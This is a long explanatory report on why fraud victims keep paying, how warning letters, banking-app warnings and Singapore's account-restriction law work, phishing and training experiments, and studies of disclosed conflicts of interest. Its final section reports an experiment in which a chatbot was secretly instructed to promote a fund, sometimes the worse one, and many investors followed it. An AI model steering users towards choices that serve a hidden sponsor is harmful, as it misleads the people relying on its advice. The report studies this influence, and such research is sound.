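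The earlier payments then become a reason to make another. Economists call money that cannot be recovered a sunk cost, and a rational person ignores it. The man who sent £12 for a prize he did not expect appears to have explained himself partly this way, since the psychologists quote a nearly identical remark, "I've already spent that", as an example of sunk cost. If both remarks are his, he was taking a cheap gamble and also trying to justify an earlier expense.

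Many victims who pay again believe they can still get their money back. The fraudster has told them that the next fee will release it, and a £50 fee to recover £500 looks worth paying to anyone who thinks the chance is better than one in ten. Proof that the money has gone should stop such people, but it might not have stopped the Exeter interviewee who wanted to make a second payment. His wife said he was "scared" of having his hopes "dashed".

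Victims who accept that they have lost their money can still pay again. In a "recovery" scam, someone posing as a lawyer, an investigator or an official offers to get the money back for a fee. The impostor may know how much the victim lost and the name of the first fraudster, either from a list or because the same people ran both scams. The victim's suspicion of the first fraudster can make the impostor more convincing, because the impostor agrees with it.

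Repeated demands can also end a scam. *Americans are inundated with suspected scams* (Thomson-DeVeaux, 2026) describes a man who sent food money to someone claiming to be on a military deployment and realised it was a scam when the requests kept coming. Susan, in the Which? study, sent about £2,200 to someone she thought was her daughter, and realised the truth when the same person asked for another £3,100. Each further request can bring the fraudster more money, but it also gives the victim new evidence of the fraud. Interviews with a few dozen victims cannot show how many people stop at the second request and how many keep paying.

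### Affection and doubt

In romance fraud, the victim also has a relationship to lose. The psychologist Monica Whitty based a model of the fraud's stages on interviews with victims. First, someone who wants a partner comes across an apparently ideal profile. The fraudster then spends weeks or months building intimacy before asking for money. More requests follow, and some victims are deceived again even after the first deception is discovered.

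*An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams* (2024) examines frauds that "fatten" a victim with attention before taking their money. In the online accounts it drew on, victims described romance scams that lasted from four weeks to six months. Because the victim is already attached when money comes up, asking whether a payment is safe also means asking whether the other person is real.

Kevin, a divorced 59-year-old, told Which? that he had doubted a woman he met on a dating site because she liked everything he liked. He tested her on obscure 1980s bands and checked that her phone number was from Chicago. Finally he asked, "Is this genuine?" She replied that he was making her cry, treating his question as an injury he could make up for only by trusting her. He felt guilty, came to believe her and sent £550 for a flight.

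Katie said the shock of losing the man she had met online felt at first more like a bereavement than a financial loss. A victim in her position who begins to have doubts can postpone both losses by paying again. The need for company can also outlast the discovery of a fraud. In its account of a study of repeat victims, AARP (2021), an American organisation for older people, describes a successful business owner who fell for romance scams because she was "petrified" of growing old alone.

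### How much of the suspicion is hindsight

Which? draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the Exeter psychologists. It argues that by the time its interviewees paid, "their belief in the scam was complete". They had raised doubts, but the fraudsters had answered them. When Ruth asked a caller how she could know he was not a fraud, he listed her recent purchases, and she concluded he worked for her bank. She no longer suspected him, so she is not an example of someone who noticed manipulation and stayed.

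Which? and Exeter interviewed different kinds of victims. Which? excluded losses below £500, and a quarter of its interviewees had dealt with impersonators, two of whom claimed to be protecting the victim's money. Moving £9,000 to a "safe account" is not a small bet, whereas Exeter's interviewees included people who had answered prize draws that cost a few pounds. Both accounts may therefore be right about the frauds they describe. Which? was also campaigning for banks to refund victims, which is easier to argue for when the victims had no doubts. One of its examples fits its conclusion poorly. Lyla, who thought she was messaging her sister about an investment, was "worried about sending the money" but hoped that it would get her family out of debt.

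All these people gave their accounts after they had learned the truth, so hindsight may have sharpened the doubts they remembered. Huang and colleagues' study is one of the few recent ones to cover the middle of a fraud, because they asked interviewees about their attempts to check the story and their difficulty in stopping. But they warn that faulty memory and later rationalisation may have affected the answers. Some victims never become certain. In a survey for the FINRA Foundation's *Confident You Can Detect Fraud* (2026), 7% of consumers said they had definitely lost money to financial fraud in the past year, and another 7% said they probably had.

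Blame could lead victims to overstate or understate the doubts they had. In the 2019 survey by DeLiema and colleagues, nearly a third of the people who had lost money thought that victims were likely to be at fault. Denying any doubts may make a victim look gullible, so someone who feels foolish may prefer to describe the payment as a deliberate bet. But admitting doubts may look reckless, and someone who wants a refund has a reason to say that they suspected nothing.

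People who knowingly risked a few pounds have little reason to report it, so studies that recruit through police or complaint files probably miss many of them, and no survey here counts them. Everyone in the 2019 survey had filed a report with the Better Business Bureau, and respondents' median loss was $600, compared with $152 in the bureau's own annual figures. In a separate survey of students in Chongqing, Huang and colleagues found that 297 of 409 victims had not gone to the police. Of these, 162 said the loss was too small and only seven mentioned embarrassment.

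Memories of actions are more reliable than memories of feelings. A husband can confirm that his wife never mentioned the prize, and Kevin's messages would show whether he questioned his girlfriend about indie bands and how long afterwards he paid.

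## What people do after a warning from police, a bank or a browser

In Western Australia, payment records show what people did after officials had told them they were probably dealing with a fraudster.

### Letters to people who are already paying

Project Sunbird began in March 2013 as a joint scheme of the state's police and its Consumer Protection agency. Police searched financial intelligence data for money going to Benin, Ghana, Nigeria, Sierra Leone and Togo, examined the senders and recipients, and gave Consumer Protection the names of likely victims. The agency then wrote to each household to warn of a possible scam and offer advice. If the payments continued, it sent a second letter addressed to the individual, urging them more strongly to stop.

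WA ScamNet, the agency's scam service, reported in its *2015 Scams Review* that 78% of people stopped sending money in the three months after a first warning letter in 2014–15. Some later started again, leaving 72% who had stopped altogether, up from 64% a year earlier. After a second letter, 62% stopped for three months and 50% stopped altogether, the latter up from 42%.

Many of the people police contact in this way do not know they may be victims, according to The Conversation's *How to tackle cyber crime before people even know they're a victim*. The first letter may have been what first made them suspicious. The second letter is a better test of whether people carry on despite a warning, and half of those sent it did. Even so, not all of them were ignoring their own doubts. Some may have disbelieved the first letter, and others may never have seen it because it went to the household.

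More people may have kept paying than the 28% to 36% the agency reported. Of the 4,708 letters the project had sent since 2013, 67% were first contacts. If the rest were second letters, the agency sent about one for every two first letters. Some people may have resumed paying after the monitoring ended, or received several reminders.

A larger problem is that the project had no control group, so nobody knows how many people would have stopped without a letter. Victims also stop when they run out of money or see through the story. The Office of Fair Trading estimated that 30% of victims fall for another scam within a year, which implies that about 70% do not, close to Sunbird's 72%. The two figures measure different things, and people in the middle of a romance fraud are probably less likely to stop unprompted than the average victim is to avoid a new scam. But the comparison shows that the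 letters could have had a large effect or almost none.

The records also cover only five destination countries. Cross (2016), in *Fraudsters change tactics as a crackdown cuts some losses*, supported the project but warned that fraudsters had begun to ask for money through other countries, prepaid cards and Australian bank accounts. The Australian accounts seemed safer to victims who knew that sending money overseas was risky. In Sunbird's records, a victim who switched to one would look like someone who had stopped sending money.

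Western Australians' reported losses to relationship fraud also fell, from A$10.9 million in 2014 to A$4.9 million in 2015. Cross pointed out that few victims report fraud and that a handful of very large losses can change the total. Over the same period, reported losses to fake inheritances and similar "beneficiary" scams rose from A$0.8 million to A$1.5 million.

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) started a national version in August 2014. In the first three months, it sent almost 1,500 letters to people in New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory, and about 60% of recipients stopped sending money overseas for at least six weeks. The ACCC said it was too early to draw firm conclusions.

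Almost three quarters of those who contacted the commission were scam victims. They had lost A$1.7 million in total, an average of A$34,000 each, which implies about 50 victims and fewer than 70 callers. So fewer than one recipient in twenty took up the offer to talk, and most of those who stopped did so without discussing it with the commission.

*Using financial intelligence to target online fraud victimisation* (Cross, 2016) reviewed both schemes and a similar one in South Australia, and supported the approach. Some victims need far more than a letter. WA ScamNet's *Project Sunbird* describes a man who had sent at least A$200,000 of other people's money to criminals overseas. In 2013 he signed a court-enforceable promise to stop collecting money for them. He broke it, and the agency took him to the Supreme Court.

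### Warnings and delays at the moment of payment

*Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023) used an imitation banking app to test several ways a bank can warn customers before their money leaves. The body that sets Britain's open-banking standards commissioned and paid for the study.

Each participant had three payments to consider: one for a new kitchen, one for a second-hand laptop and one for overdue tax. One payment was fraudulent and contained clues to the fraud. Participants had an incentive to make the genuine payments and refuse the fraudulent one. The analysis covered 8,958 people who completed all three tasks.

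In the control group, whose app carried warnings much like those already in use, 22% made the fraudulent payment. Extra messages about how much the customer could lose and about what other people do reduced this to about 18%. Prominent buttons for cancelling the payment or saving it for later reduced it to about 10%. The best version combined the buttons with warnings that appeared mainly when a payment looked risky, and 4% of the people who used it paid the fraudster.

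The buttons gave customers no new evidence about the payment. Akesson and colleagues had expected a clear exit to help people who distrust the other side but cannot bring themselves to stop, and a delay to weaken a fraudster's time pressure. The result fits that explanation, but the buttons also led people to abandon genuine payments. Buttons alone reduced the share of genuine payments completed from 57% to about 43%. In the best version, the share was 50%, a modest drop given that this version removed four fifths of the fraudulent payments.

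When the fraud came third in the order of tasks instead of first, the messages about losses no longer had a significant effect, perhaps because people had stopped paying attention to them. The combination of buttons and targeted warnings still worked, reducing fraudulent payments from 27% to 5% when the fraud came first and from 18% to 1% when it came third.

A real fraudster may be on the phone while the customer reads the warning. He can tell her in advance that the bank will ask questions and coach her to say that she is paying a builder. He can even present the warning as proof that criminals have infiltrated the bank. The experiment had no such caller, and its participants knew from the start that some requests might be fraudulent, so it provides little evidence about coached victims. Messages about losses did not change how participants responded to the fraudulent tax demand, perhaps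 because they feared the law more than losing money. A real caller can reinforce that fear of the law during the call.

A person who steps in can question the scammer's story, but the customer then has to decide which caller to believe. Banks in Singapore now address this by sending a notification through their own app when they phone a customer. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports that police and their partners prevented losses of at least S$127.1 million in the first half of 2026 by intervening early with victims. This figure is an estimate of what victims would otherwise have lost. Actual losses in the same period were S$410.6 million. Police also report that scammers who impersonate officials still collect cash in person or have victims deposit it at cash machines, which gives banks less opportunity to question a transfer.

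### Singapore's power to stop a victim's payments

Singapore has gone beyond warnings and passed a law. In 80.8% of the scams reported there in the first half of 2026, victims made the transfers themselves, so securing their accounts against intruders would not have helped. The Star's *Tough love to protect scam victims* (2024) describes a bill aimed at people who insist they are not being scammed despite evidence that they are. Parliament passed it in January 2025 as the Protection from Scams Act, which took effect that July.

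Under the Act, police can order banks to restrict the accounts of someone who is likely to send money to a scammer, hand over cash or borrow for the scammer's benefit, if they judge this necessary to protect that person. The Star's *Police can freeze bank accounts for scam protection* (2025) reports that police consider whether the person has already paid the scammer and is still in contact with them. An order can block transfers, cash machine use, credit and transactions at a bank counter. The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams* reports that each order lasts 30 days and police can renew it up to five times, for a maximum of about six months. The person can still withdraw money for living expenses.

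Police had issued only 12 orders by 15 February 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). Nine were still in force. Police had lifted one because they no longer thought the person was at risk, and two had run for the maximum six months. Those two people may have kept believing the fraudster throughout, although the ministry did not say what they believed or did afterwards. Ten of the 12 people had asked to withdraw money for daily expenses, and police had agreed.

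The objection is that adults are entitled to spend their own money badly. People may gamble, invest foolishly or support an ungrateful lover without asking the police. Police can also be wrong about whether a lover is real, and even a correct order leaves an innocent person asking permission to buy groceries. In September 2026, Members of Parliament raised a related concern about a separate law that lets police have accounts linked to scams disabled. CNA's *Gho Sze Kee on Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (2026) reports one member's warning that suspicion alone could trigger serious action.

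The government replies that an order is temporary and a last resort. The minister Sun Xueling gave the example of a 64-year-old woman who lost S$400,000 to a supposed lover. A stronger reply is that the woman chose to give her savings to a man who does not exist, not to the criminal who received them, so an order that stops her protects what she actually wants.

This reply works for people who have been deceived about whom they are paying, but not for the Exeter interviewee, who understood the bet when he sent £12 for a prize he did not expect to receive. The conditions The Star describes concern what a person is likely to do, so they could in principle cover someone who admits the offer is probably a scam. Police are unlikely to freeze an account over £12, but the same issue would arise if someone knowingly bet their life savings.

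Softer limits, such as a cap on each transfer, would answer part of the objection. When a member of Parliament asked about these limits, the ministry replied that it would not make them a priority because banks would have to make significant changes to their systems.

### Answering a prize letter that might be a scam

Warnings reach people at different stages of a fraud. An experiment can measure both people's doubt and their willingness to respond at the start of one. For *Call to Claim your Prize* (2018), Wood, Liu and colleagues wrote a prize letter based on 25 real ones that had drawn in victims, then asked American adults online how likely they were to call its phone number.

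The researchers expected 5% to 10% of participants to be willing to call. In the first experiment, with 211 people, 48.8% were at least somewhat likely to call, although only 19% were very likely to. When asked about the risks, 61% said the letter might be a scam. The paper does not report how many people were in both groups, but because the percentages add up to about 110%, at least about 10% of participants must have recognised a possible scam and still been willing to call. The true share could be as high as 49%.

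The researchers asked about risks only after people had said whether they would call. Some may not have thought of a scam until they had to name a risk. Many also had mixed views of the offer. Of all participants, 63.5% thought it was legitimate, so at least a quarter thought this and also named a scam as a risk.

The second experiment, with 291 people, added a fee for activating the $50,000 prize. One group could activate it for free, while the other two had to pay $5 or $100. Overall, 25.7% were willing to call and pay any fee, and 58% mentioned a possible scam. Because these percentages add up to less than 100%, it is possible that nobody who mentioned a scam was willing to call and pay.

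The fees roughly test whether people take a calculated gamble. Paying $5 for a chance at $50,000 breaks even if the chance is one in 10,000, while paying $100 requires one in 500, so someone who worked out the odds might easily accept the first bet and refuse the second. Yet average willingness on a seven-point scale was 2.48 at $5 and 2.39 at $100, compared with 3.19 when the call was free. A fee put people off, but its size hardly mattered. Perhaps people treated any fee as a warning sign, or perhaps they did not think hard about hypothetical money, since they earned 50 cents for taking part and could not lose anything.

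In both experiments, people who saw more risk were less willing to call, and Wood, Hengerer and colleagues found the same pattern again in *Why comply?*. So suspicion counted against the offer, but for some people the possible benefit outweighed it. In *Why are there so many suckers?*, Wood (2018) compares such scams to unofficial lotteries and argues that people overestimate their ability to back out later. A free call looks harmless to someone who plans to hang up at the first request for money, but the fraudster learns from it whom to target.

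### Clicking out of curiosity

Wood's participants said what they would do, but Zinaida Benenson and her colleagues at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg recorded actual behavior. They sent people a link to supposed party photographs from an invented stranger and recorded how they responded. The link led to a page that denied access.

In the first study, 56% of email recipients and 38% of Facebook recipients clicked. In the second, described by Benenson, Gassmann and Landwirth (2017) in *Unpacking Spear Phishing Susceptibility*, 1,255 people received a message about a New Year's Eve party, and 20% of email recipients and 42.5% of Facebook recipients clicked. The first message addressed people by name and the second did not, which may explain the drop among email users.

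FAU's *One in two users click on links from unknown senders* (2016), a university press release, reports that 78% of participants said afterwards that they knew unknown links could be dangerous. But a student who knew the general risk could still have trusted this particular link, thinking that Sabrina was someone from the party.

Of the 117 people in the second study who admitted clicking and explained why, 34% were curious about the pictures. They knew the pictures could not be meant for them but wanted to see them anyway. Another 27% said the message fitted what they had been doing, and 16% thought they might know the sender.

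A few had considered the danger. Thirteen relied on technical protection, such as antivirus software or the university's network. Eight were afraid that a stranger had pictures of them. One of these eight wrote that the fear was very strong "although I felt unsafe", and clicked despite noticing a danger because not knowing whether the stranger had pictures seemed worse.

Suspicion also stopped many people from clicking. Half of the 502 respondents who said they had not clicked gave suspicion of fraud as a reason. It is hard to tell how many of those who clicked were also suspicious, because some of them did not report clicking. In the second study, 16% of survey respondents said they had clicked, while the server recorded clicks from 25% of all recipients. The researchers suggest that people forgot. People who clicked may also have been less likely to answer the survey.

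Benenson and colleagues note that earlier research found that users rarely notice passive signs of danger on a web page but more often heed warnings that interrupt them. False alarms make such warnings less effective. If only one warning in a thousand marked a real attack, someone who clicked past all of them would come to no harm 999 times, and each harmless click would make the next warning easier to dismiss. Herley described users who came to ignore certificate warnings in this way.

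### Training people before an attack

Employers often send their staff fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. In the largest controlled test of recent years, Ho, Mirian and colleagues followed more than 19,500 employees of a Californian healthcare organisation for eight months (*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, 2025). They randomly assigned staff to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page if they clicked.

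Across ten fake emails, trained staff clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email mattered far more, with fewer than 3% of staff clicking on a message about an Outlook password and about 30% on one about holiday policy. How recently someone had completed the annual security course made no significant difference.

More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive lesson were less likely to click later, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues also describe an earlier trial by other researchers in which emails that warned of consequences for future failures worked as well as training. This suggests that being reminded of the threat matters more than the lesson.

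Training can backfire. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 fake-email campaigns among 19,341 university employees. People who clicked on one fake email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who had not clicked. Most of this gap arose because some people are always more likely to click. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

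The researchers suggest that clicking without consequences may embolden people. But everyone who clicked also saw a training page, so the estimate cannot separate the effect of the page from that of the harmless click. Pages that appealed to emotion or urged people to report suspicious messages largely eliminated the increase.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) is more favourable. It reports that continuous training with immediate feedback reduced susceptibility by 52% within six to eight months, although it acknowledges that other influences may remain. A fall over time is weaker evidence than a difference between groups that received the same emails, because click rates in the Californian trial ranged from under 3% to about 30% depending on the email.

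### Comparing outside warnings with training

The table sets the main results side by side. The figures for training are simple averages across the ten emails in the Californian trial.

| Intervention | Result without it | Result with it |
|---|---|---|
| First Sunbird letter, 2014–15 | Unknown | 72% stopped paying |
| Second Sunbird letter, 2014–15 | Unknown | 50% stopped paying |
| National letters, 2014 | Unknown | About 60% stopped for at least six weeks |
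| Messages about losses in a banking app | 22% paid the fraudster | About 18% paid |
| Targeted warnings with cancel and delay buttons | 22% paid the fraudster | 4% paid |
| Phishing training | About 14% clicked | About 12% clicked |

The 72% and the 1.7 points can't be compared directly, because the first is the share of people who stopped paying after Sunbird's letters and the second is a difference between two groups. If 70% of Sunbird's recipients would have stopped anyway, the letters had about the same effect as the training. The figures therefore don't establish that a specific warning to someone who is already paying works far better than general training.

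The banking experiment is better evidence that a warning tied to a particular payment can change what people do, because it had a control group. The warning reduced fraudulent payments by about 80%, while training reduced clicks by about 12%. These figures are only loosely comparable, since the banking participants knew they were looking for fraud, while the healthcare staff were busy with their jobs. Making the warning specific was not enough, because targeted warnings without the buttons did not significantly reduce fraud.

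Consumer Protection could measure the effect of its letters by writing to a random selection of likely victims a month later than the rest. If the letters work, though, people in the delayed group would lose money while they waited.

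## Experiments on advice from people with a conflict of interest

Rules in medicine and finance rely on disclosure to deal with conflicts of interest, so an adviser who earns a commission often has to disclose it. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found across six experiments that this disclosure can make people trust advice less but follow it more.

### A choice between two lotteries

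For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh and paired them with strangers. One person in each pair was the adviser and the other was the chooser, who would roll one of two dice for a small prize. The best prize on die A was a $20 Amazon voucher, while the best prizes on die B were $5 vouchers. In a pilot test, 98% of people preferred die A. The adviser wrote a recommendation on a sheet that listed all the prizes, handed it to the chooser and watched them decide.

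Some advisers earned a die roll of their own whatever the chooser did. Of these, 93% recommended die A, and 93% of their choosers took it. The other advisers earned a roll only if the chooser took die B, and most of them recommended B. The researchers told some of this group to keep quiet about their interest and made the rest write a statement that ended "it is in my interest that you choose die B".

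When advisers recommended B without disclosing their conflict of interest, 53% of choosers took it, compared with 81% when advisers disclosed it. Choosers who were told of the conflict could see from the prize list that the advice was bad. They also trusted the adviser less, as measured by how much they agreed that the adviser had put the chooser's interests first. But they felt a stronger desire to help the adviser and more discomfort at the thought of refusing.

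Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect, after an American word for a beggar. People often give to a beggar who asks them directly, even when they would rather have avoided him. Similarly, the adviser means the disclosure as a warning, but the chooser may take it as a request for a favour. The choosers do not seem to have been rewarding honesty, since they rated advisers who disclosed a conflict as no more honest than those who kept quiet. They also do not seem to have enjoyed being generous, since disclosure left them less pleased with their choice.

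The second experiment raised the top prize to $50 and used mostly students. Larger prizes made people less likely to follow bad advice when the adviser kept quiet about the conflict of interest, but not when the adviser disclosed it. In the sixth experiment, a roll of 6 won a mystery gift, which was one Twix bar on die A and two on die B. Only the adviser knew what the gift was, so the adviser had some real expertise. Disclosure again made people more likely to follow the advice.

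The table covers the five experiments in which choosers made a single decision in front of the adviser. It includes only pairs in which the adviser recommended the worse die. The ratings are averages on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Experiment and disclosure | Took the worse die | Trust | Wish to help | Discomfort at refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: none | 53% | 3.35 | 3.03 | 2.57 |
| 1: by the adviser | 81% | 2.86 | 3.44 | 3.14 |
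| 2, larger prizes: none | 36% | 3.12 | 2.84 | 2.44 |
| 2, larger prizes: by the adviser | 82% | 2.48 | 3.54 | 3.39 |
| 3: by an outsider | 52% | 2.76 | 3.07 | 2.48 |
| 3: by the adviser | 84% | 2.97 | 3.77 | 3.32 |
| 4: by an outsider, adviser unaware | 47% | 2.53 | 3.18 | 2.74 |
| 4: by an outsider, adviser aware | 72% | 2.78 | 3.33 | 2.83 |
| 4: by the adviser | 92% | 2.69 | 3.96 | 3.73 |
| 6, expert adviser: none | 64% | 3.43 | 3.07 | Not asked |
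| 6, expert adviser: by the adviser | 87% | 2.47 | 3.67 | Not asked |

Even a chance at $50 is far less than someone can lose on a bad pension. Sah and colleagues cite experiments in which people behaved much the same when the stakes rose tenfold, but also one in which higher stakes changed behaviour.

### What weakens the pressure

In the third experiment, the researchers disclosed the adviser's interest in a note on the back of the chooser's instructions and asked the chooser not to mention it. Choosers followed the advice 52% of the time, compared with 84% when the adviser disclosed the interest in person, though trust was about the same. This suggests that the information itself lowers trust and that hearing it from the adviser adds the pressure to comply.

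The fourth experiment tested whether it matters that both sides know about the disclosure. When the adviser knew that the chooser was aware of the conflict of interest, 72% of choosers took the worse die, compared with 47% when the adviser did not know. A chooser whose adviser does not know can reject the advice without seeming to refuse the adviser a favour.

Neither experiment had a group that received no disclosure, so they show that a notice from an outsider does less harm than a personal admission, but not that it protects anyone. The 52% in the third experiment is almost the same as the 53% who took bad advice without any disclosure in the first.

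The fifth experiment gave choosers some privacy. Their advisers stood to receive a $5 voucher by email if the chooser took B. Privacy reduced compliance overall, but when the adviser left before the decision, 59% of choosers still followed bad advice after a disclosure, compared with 15% without one. One reason disclosure raised compliance may be that the adviser would later learn the decision from whether the voucher arrived. Some choosers may also have wanted the adviser, a stranger, to have the $5.

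Other choosers decided in front of the adviser and could change their minds once the adviser had gone. After a disclosure, 88% at first took the worse die, but only 50% kept it. Without a disclosure, 28% took it and none of them switched. Everyone knew about the second chance beforehand, so some choosers may have agreed out of politeness while already planning to switch. A cooling-off period could help real customers in the same way, by letting them cancel a purchase once they are away from the salesman.

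Removing the pressure does not guarantee that people will act on a disclosure. Sah and other researchers tested this with just over 1,900 patients at the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group. Before their appointments, some patients received a letter about their doctor's financial ties to industry, which were worth at least $20,000. Afterwards, 57% of these patients knew about the ties. But compared with patients who had received an ordinary appointment letter, they trusted their doctors just as much and were no more likely to miss or cancel the appointment.

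### The fear of making an accusation

Few patients feel obliged to raise their doctor's income, but they may comply with his advice to avoid seeming to distrust him. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) call this insinuation anxiety in *The Limits of Transparency*. A patient who declines to join a drug trial normally seems cautious, or content with her current drug. If her doctor has disclosed that he receives a fee for recruiting her, her refusal may suggest that she thinks he is corrupt.

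The same three researchers later tested this fear in four experiments. In three of them, participants imagined being a patient and listened to a recording of a doctor. The researchers asked participants whether they worried that refusing the doctor's advice would signal to him that they thought he was biased.

In the first experiment, with 112 people, disclosing a referral fee raised this worry from 2.41 to 3.13 on a five-point scale and lowered trust from 4.02 to 3.68. People's willingness to follow the advice did not change significantly. In the second, with 785 people, disclosure raised the worry but reduced the wish to help the doctor, which is good evidence that these are separate pressures. Saying that the law required the disclosure made little difference. A notice from the clinic's director caused somewhat less worry than a disclosure by the doctor.

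In the second and third experiments, disclosure made people less willing to follow the advice. Distrust therefore outweighed the worry, at least when people heard the doctor only in a recording. People may find it easier to imagine refusing a doctor than to actually refuse one.

The fourth experiment was conducted in person, on a ferry between Connecticut and Long Island. A man offered 253 passengers $5 to complete a short survey. They could then exchange the $5 for a draw that paid between nothing and $10, with an average of $4.72. The man earned 50 cents whenever someone chose the draw. Only 8% chose it when he made no recommendation, and 20% did when he recommended it. When he mentioned before recommending it that he would get a small bonus, 42% chose it, although passengers trusted him less. When he mentioned the draw's risk instead of his bonus, 17% chose it, so the extra conversation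 does not explain the result.

The ferry experiment gives stronger evidence that disclosure can increase compliance than that insinuation anxiety causes the increase. This anxiety was only slightly higher among passengers who heard about the bonus, and the difference could be due to chance. Their wish to help was not significantly higher either. Compliance rose only among women, from 15% to 47%, which the researchers had not predicted. The same man played the interviewer throughout, so the results may depend on how he came across. Choosing the draw cost passengers an average of 28 cents, so they gave up little money to avoid an awkward moment.

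The pressure a person feels probably depends on their relationship with the adviser. People expect a used-car salesman to want a sale, so a customer who walks away is hardly accusing him of anything, though she may feel unkind if he has mentioned his sales target. If the seller is a close friend, refusing the car can imply that she thinks he would cheat her.

### Disclosure as a sign of expertise

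Disclosure has raised trust in other settings. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) reports a field study and five experiments on blogs. Readers who saw a notice that a company had paid the blogger trusted her more and thought better of her recommendation. They seem to have taken the payment as a sign that she knew her subject. The effect weakened when readers took time to think about the notice.

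In one experiment, a blogger praised a flat-hunting website that had paid her for the review. Fewer than half of the readers who were shown a notice about the payment remembered the notice. It was supposed to make readers suspicious but did not do so for those who forgot it, so they differ from the choosers who distrusted an adviser and followed the advice anyway.

Sah and other colleagues found something similar in more than 250 recorded consultations about early prostate cancer, which doctors can treat with surgery or radiation. Some surgeons admitted a bias towards surgery, and 71% of their patients had it, compared with 26% of the other surgeons' patients. Those surgeons may have differed in other ways, so the researchers also showed about 450 men a filmed consultation and randomly varied whether the surgeon admitted his bias. Of the men who saw the admission, 74% chose surgery, compared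 with 65% of those who didn't. But the filmed surgeon also said he knew more about surgery than radiation, and the men may have responded more to this claim of expertise than to the admission of bias.

### Advisers who exaggerate after disclosing

Disclosure can also make the advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked students to estimate the value of the coins in six jars. Robertson (2010) explains in *Biased Advice* that the estimators glimpsed each jar from a distance, while advisers could handle it and knew the range of its possible values. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses, but some advisers earned more when the estimators guessed high.

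Advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated more when the estimators knew about the conflict. The estimators did not allow for the extra exaggeration, so disclosure left them with less money and the advisers with more. The phone customer would likewise allow too little for the salesman's bias if a disclosure rule led the salesman to exaggerate more.

Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest have two likely reasons to exaggerate. They may expect the listener to discount their advice and inflate it to compensate, or they may feel that misleading a warned listener is acceptable. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) tested these reasons separately. Many of the advisers who changed their advice after a disclosure made it more biased, although a smaller group made it less biased, apparently to stay believable. In another study, participants judged misleading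 advice less unethical if a disclosure came first.

The first die-roll experiment also hinted that disclosure eased advisers' consciences. If the chooser took B, the adviser could then pick either die for a roll of their own. Of the advisers who had disclosed their interest, 62% picked the better die, A, compared with 33% of those who had not. The advisers who had not disclosed their interest may have picked B to convince themselves that it was not such bad advice.

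An unbiased second opinion can make disclosure more useful. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people took advice from a single conflicted adviser almost at face value, whether or not they knew of the conflict, but gave it less weight when an unbiased adviser was also available. Even then, disclosure seemed to work only if people received both opinions at once, knew which was which and could easily see the bias. Robertson, who repeated the coin-jar task online, also found that disclosure helped when unbiased advice was available, but his participants were poor judges of when they needed unbiased advice. Disclosure could also hurt them when a conflicted adviser gave sound advice, because they discounted it.

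In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy studied advisers with reputations to protect in a coin-jar experiment and concluded that competition for clients may keep advisers honest without compulsory disclosure. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) argue that laboratory studies in which disclosure works well often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. It is much harder to discount advice from a doctor who sincerely believes in the drug she is paid to promote.

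### Whether the pressure carries over to software

A chatbot earns no commission and has no feelings to hurt, and its user normally decides in private, so the user should feel less pressure to help the adviser or avoid offending it. According to MIT Sloan, Sussman and Yang found that people are more likely to turn to AI for advice when they are embarrassed, because it does not judge them. But people who feel free to ask a chatbot something may not feel as free to reject its answer. They can be polite to software and respond to its flattery, and a company still gains when they comply.

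Few experiments have studied AI advisers with disclosed interests. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a set of human judgements about adverts in chatbot answers, notes that researchers have done little systematic work on the effects of disclosing such adverts. OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in January 2026, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026).

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) is the closest counterpart to the die-roll experiments. Participants chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary share index. Fund A charged 2 units per contribution and 9% of the final value, while fund B charged 6 units and 3%. For someone contributing 50 units at a time, A was better because (50 − 2) × 0.91 is 43.7, while (50 − 6) × 0.97 is 42.7. For someone contributing 100, B was better. One fund beat the other whatever the index did, but few people could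 see this at a glance.

The researchers secretly instructed a chatbot to promote one of the funds, chosen at random. They presented it to some investors as a neutral AI adviser. They told others that it belonged to their bank and that another participant, who represented the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on the investor's choice. Another group received advice from a person who they knew could earn the same kind of bonus.

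| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90% | 35% |
| Ordinary person, interest disclosed | 80% | 49% |

Without advice, 64% of participants chose the better fund. Greubel and colleagues had expected the disclosure to make investors more sceptical of the bank's chatbot, but it had no measurable effect. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the margin of error was about 8 percentage points either way, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the disclosure.

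The disclosure also did not increase compliance, unlike the advisers' admissions in the die-roll experiments. But investors did not know which fund earned the bonus or how large it was, so they could only guess which choice would benefit the bank and had little to help them correct for its bias. The bank's name may also have made the chatbot seem more expert and offset some distrust. The researchers asked investors how satisfied they were with the advice and how much it had influenced them, but not whether they trusted the chatbot. The stakes were also low, since choosing the worse fund cost an investor less than 10p on average under the experiment's payment formula.

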